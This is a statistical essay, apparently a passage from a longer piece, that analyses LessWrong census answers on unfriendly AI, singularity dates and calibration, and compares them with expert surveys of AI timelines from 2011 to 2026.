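Two faults in the singularity question lasted much longer. In 2016 ingres advised the next organiser to define the singularity and to stop treating blank answers as if they meant something. In 2013, for example, 1,502 people estimated the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, but only 1,195 gave a year for the singularity. If the other 307 all thought it would never happen, counting them would move the median from the published 2090 to the date 63% of the way through the ordered answers, which falls before the upper quartile of 2150.

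### Votes for unfriendly AI

From 2011 to 2014, Yvain calculated the AI share as a percentage of roughly the whole sample, including people who skipped the question. The 2016 figure excludes them. To make all five censuses comparable, the fourth column below counts only votes for the eight disasters that appeared every time. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Census | Responses | AI share as published (%) | AI share of votes for the eight disasters (%) | Median singularity year |
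|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 16.5 | 18.3 | 2080 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 13.5 | 14.7 | not published |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 2090 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 2090 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 17.2 | 17.6 | 2080 |
| 2017 | about 300 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 61 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 186 | – | – | 2043 |
| 2023 | 558 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 279 | – | – | 2040 |

In 2012 unfriendly AI fell to third, behind engineered pandemics (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%). It was only 11 votes behind environmental collapse, so its rank means little. The fall in its share is stronger evidence of a real change, since two random samples from the same population would differ by this much only about 3% of the time.

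But the share choosing AI could have fallen without anybody changing their mind, because many of the 2012 respondents were new. Yvain estimated that about 500 people had taken both surveys. If those 500 chose AI at the 2011 rate, only about 12% of the other respondents had to choose it to produce the 2012 result. That is plausible, because regular posters were more likely than lurkers to have taken both surveys, and in 2011 the members most attached to the forum were the most likely to choose AI.

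The *2016 lesswrong diaspora survey analysis* reports that the AI share rose by one point after 2014, but that rise comes from the change in method. On the common basis, the two figures are the same. Nuclear war did gain votes, moving from just behind AI in 2014 to well ahead of it in 2016. The analysis does not settle whether world events or new respondents caused this.

The answer options also changed slightly. From 2013, the environmental option mentioned global warming, which may have attracted some votes. In 2016, respondents could choose "other", and 35 did.

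Engineered pandemics came first in all five censuses. After the 2014 results, one commenter complained that the community had done almost nothing about the risk it feared most, and resolved to do more than comment on it again. A second replied that the United States already spent about $6 billion a year on biosecurity, far more than anyone spent on dangers from AI, so a typical reader could contribute more elsewhere. A third pointed out that people can donate money whatever their skills.

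The 2014 census also gives better evidence of support for the Singularity Institute than the disaster vote does. *2014 Survey Results* reports that respondents rated their agreement with the institute's mission at a mean of 3.9 and a median of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, although only 16.2% named unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe. Evidently many people who put another disaster first still agreed with the mission. This supports the commenters who argued in 2011 that a low vote for AI did not mean the institute had failed to persuade its readers.

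### Dates for the singularity

In both the 2013 and 2014 censuses, the median predicted date for the singularity was 2090, with quartiles of 2060 and 2150. The 2013 mean was about 167 billion because some people filled the answer box with nines. After Yvain and Ozy removed the absurd answers, the mean fell to 2150 and the median moved by only one year.

The median's move from 2080 to 2090 and back isn't evidence of a trend, because the forum's membership and the question both changed between censuses. The 2012 census added an instruction to assume a singularity, which could have moved the median either way. The 2016 census also drew on a wider population, including people who rarely visited the forum.

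The drop in the median after 2016 is much larger, at nearly 40 years. Chance would shift a median from a sample of this size by only a few years. The quartiles in *2022 Survey Results* were 2035 and 2060, so three quarters of the people who gave a date expected a singularity by 2060, compared with only about a quarter in 2014.

In 2022, 18% of respondents worked in AI, up from 3.9% in 2011, but that cannot explain much of the drop in the median. Even if 18% of the 132 usable dates came from these people, and all of those dates were earlier than the median, removing them would raise the median only to about 2049.

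A broader change in membership is harder to rule out. The 2022 sample was about a sixteenth the size of the 2016 one, and only a quarter of respondents said they had taken an earlier census. The readers who remained may have been those who always expected a singularity soon. Screwtape would have needed to match people's new answers to their old ones to measure how far individuals changed their minds. The question's wording may also have changed, since the results posts for 2022 and 2024 give only a short question about when the singularity will occur, without the instruction to assume that it will.

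Even so, a real change of opinion probably explains part of the drop, because AI had improved greatly since 2016 and AI researchers had also moved their forecasts earlier. The further drop in 2024, to 2040, is too small to interpret.

The answers on catastrophe also became more pessimistic. The median chance respondents gave of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe was 80% in every census from 2011 to 2016. In 2022 it was 70%, and a quarter of respondents gave 30% or less, though here too the sample was small and different.

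### Were the respondents good at judging their own accuracy?

Yvain tested calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right about 30% of the time on answers they are 30% sure of.

The 2011 survey asked respondents when Isaac Newton published the *Principia* and how sure they were that their answer was close enough. On average they were 34.3% sure, and 41.9% were right, so they were somewhat underconfident. Those who gave themselves more than an even chance were well calibrated, but calibration was worse at the extremes. Of those who said they had no chance of being right, 16.7% were right, and of those who said they were certain, 28.6% were wrong.

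A year later, Yvain asked respondents for the birth year of Thomas Bayes, after whom Bayes's theorem is named, and accepted any answer within 20 years of 1701. People who were about 50% sure of their answer were right only 17% of the time. Yvain called the results "atrocious" and wondered whether lurkers were to blame, but about 210 established members did no better.

Average confidence had hardly changed, at 33.6%, but accuracy had fallen to about 16%. This suggests that the difference lay mostly in the question. One reader of *2012 Survey Results* pointed out that Bayes's essay appeared after his death, when he would have been 62. Anyone who roughly knew the essay's date and assumed that Bayes was in his thirties at the time would place his birth about 30 years too late. The reader thought this explained half of the error.

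This is why a single trivia question is a poor test of calibration. Suppose a thousand people correctly report a 30% chance of being right on questions of a certain kind. Over many such questions, they will be right about 30% of the time. But on any one question, a shared clue may lead nearly all of them to the right answer or the wrong one, so having many respondents does not make up for having only one question. In 2024, when Screwtape asked for the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo, respondents were 19.7% sure on average and nobody was right.

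Yvain used ten questions in 2014, which was a better test because a single question can suggest either underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on which one is asked. He concluded that people were badly underconfident on the easy questions and badly overconfident on the hard ones. For example, 87% were right about the name of the chief Norse god, and average confidence was 75%. Only 7% were right about the best-selling computer game, and average confidence was 22%. A commenter added up each person's answers and found that people expected to get 4.79 right on average but got 4.40.

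The commenter also found that people with closer ties to LessWrong were slightly less overconfident. Members with at least 1,000 karma overestimated their score by 0.14 questions, compared with 0.39 for everyone. Yvain, however, thought veterans did no better than newcomers.

Even good calibration on trivia would be weak evidence that people can predict the date of the singularity. They can check their guesses about historical dates and learn from their mistakes, but they can't yet do that with the singularity. The census also collected only one year from each person, with no measure of their uncertainty.

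### Two conference surveys from 2011

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a conference on machine intelligence. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked the participants when machines would reach human level and received 35 responses. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050, according to *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011). The median was 2028 for a 10% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance.

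Another survey that year, at the AGI-11 conference, received 60 responses. Nearly half of the respondents expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can, to arrive before 2030. The median answer was therefore probably not long after that.

The LessWrong median of 2080 was about 30 years later than the Oxford median, and the gap with the AGI-11 median was even larger. But the LessWrong date was for a singularity and the Oxford date was for human-level AI, which may arrive well before one. Someone could agree with both medians by expecting human-level AI in 2050 and a singularity 30 years later. Respondents who expected a machine to improve itself very quickly would have put the two events close together, so for them the gap would be a real disagreement.

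The surveys also sampled different groups. Most LessWrong respondents had no professional connection to AI, whereas the Oxford participants had chosen to attend a conference about its future. AGI-11 was a conference on AGI, and few people would spend their careers trying to build something they thought would be impossible for a century. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* warns that several groups in surveys of this kind probably include too many people who expect human-level AI soon.

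That overview shows that the Oxford result was fairly typical. In seven surveys, the median year for an even chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. A large 2016 survey of AI researchers gave later dates, from 2056 to at least 2106, depending on how the question was worded. The LessWrong respondents may have given later dates than conference audiences partly because the singularity requires more than human-level AI, and because fewer of them had a professional stake in AI.

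### More recent forecasts

The 2016 survey was the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which its organiser repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results had not yet been published in October 2025, according to a post on LessWrong.ru (2025). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In the 2022 round, that date was 2060.

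The researchers were also asked about a milestone that sounds almost the same, when machines could fully automate every occupation. Their answer was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, more than twice the gap between LessWrong and the Oxford conference in 2011, so even experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the event is described.

In February 2026, 59 attendees of an event answered a smaller survey about AI risk and timelines. Their median year for an even chance of AGI was earlier, at 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Like the conference audiences of 2011, the respondents were a small, self-selected group.

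Yvain (Scott Alexander) co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario with still earlier dates, with Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of that year. The scenario describes one possible course of events, so 2027 is not a median like the survey dates.

The scenario closely resembles Yudkowsky's version of the singularity. A respondent who had that version in mind and accepted the scenario's dates would expect a singularity decades before 2080. Someone who thought that factories, laws and habits would take generations to adapt could accept the same dates for AI research and still put the singularity much later.
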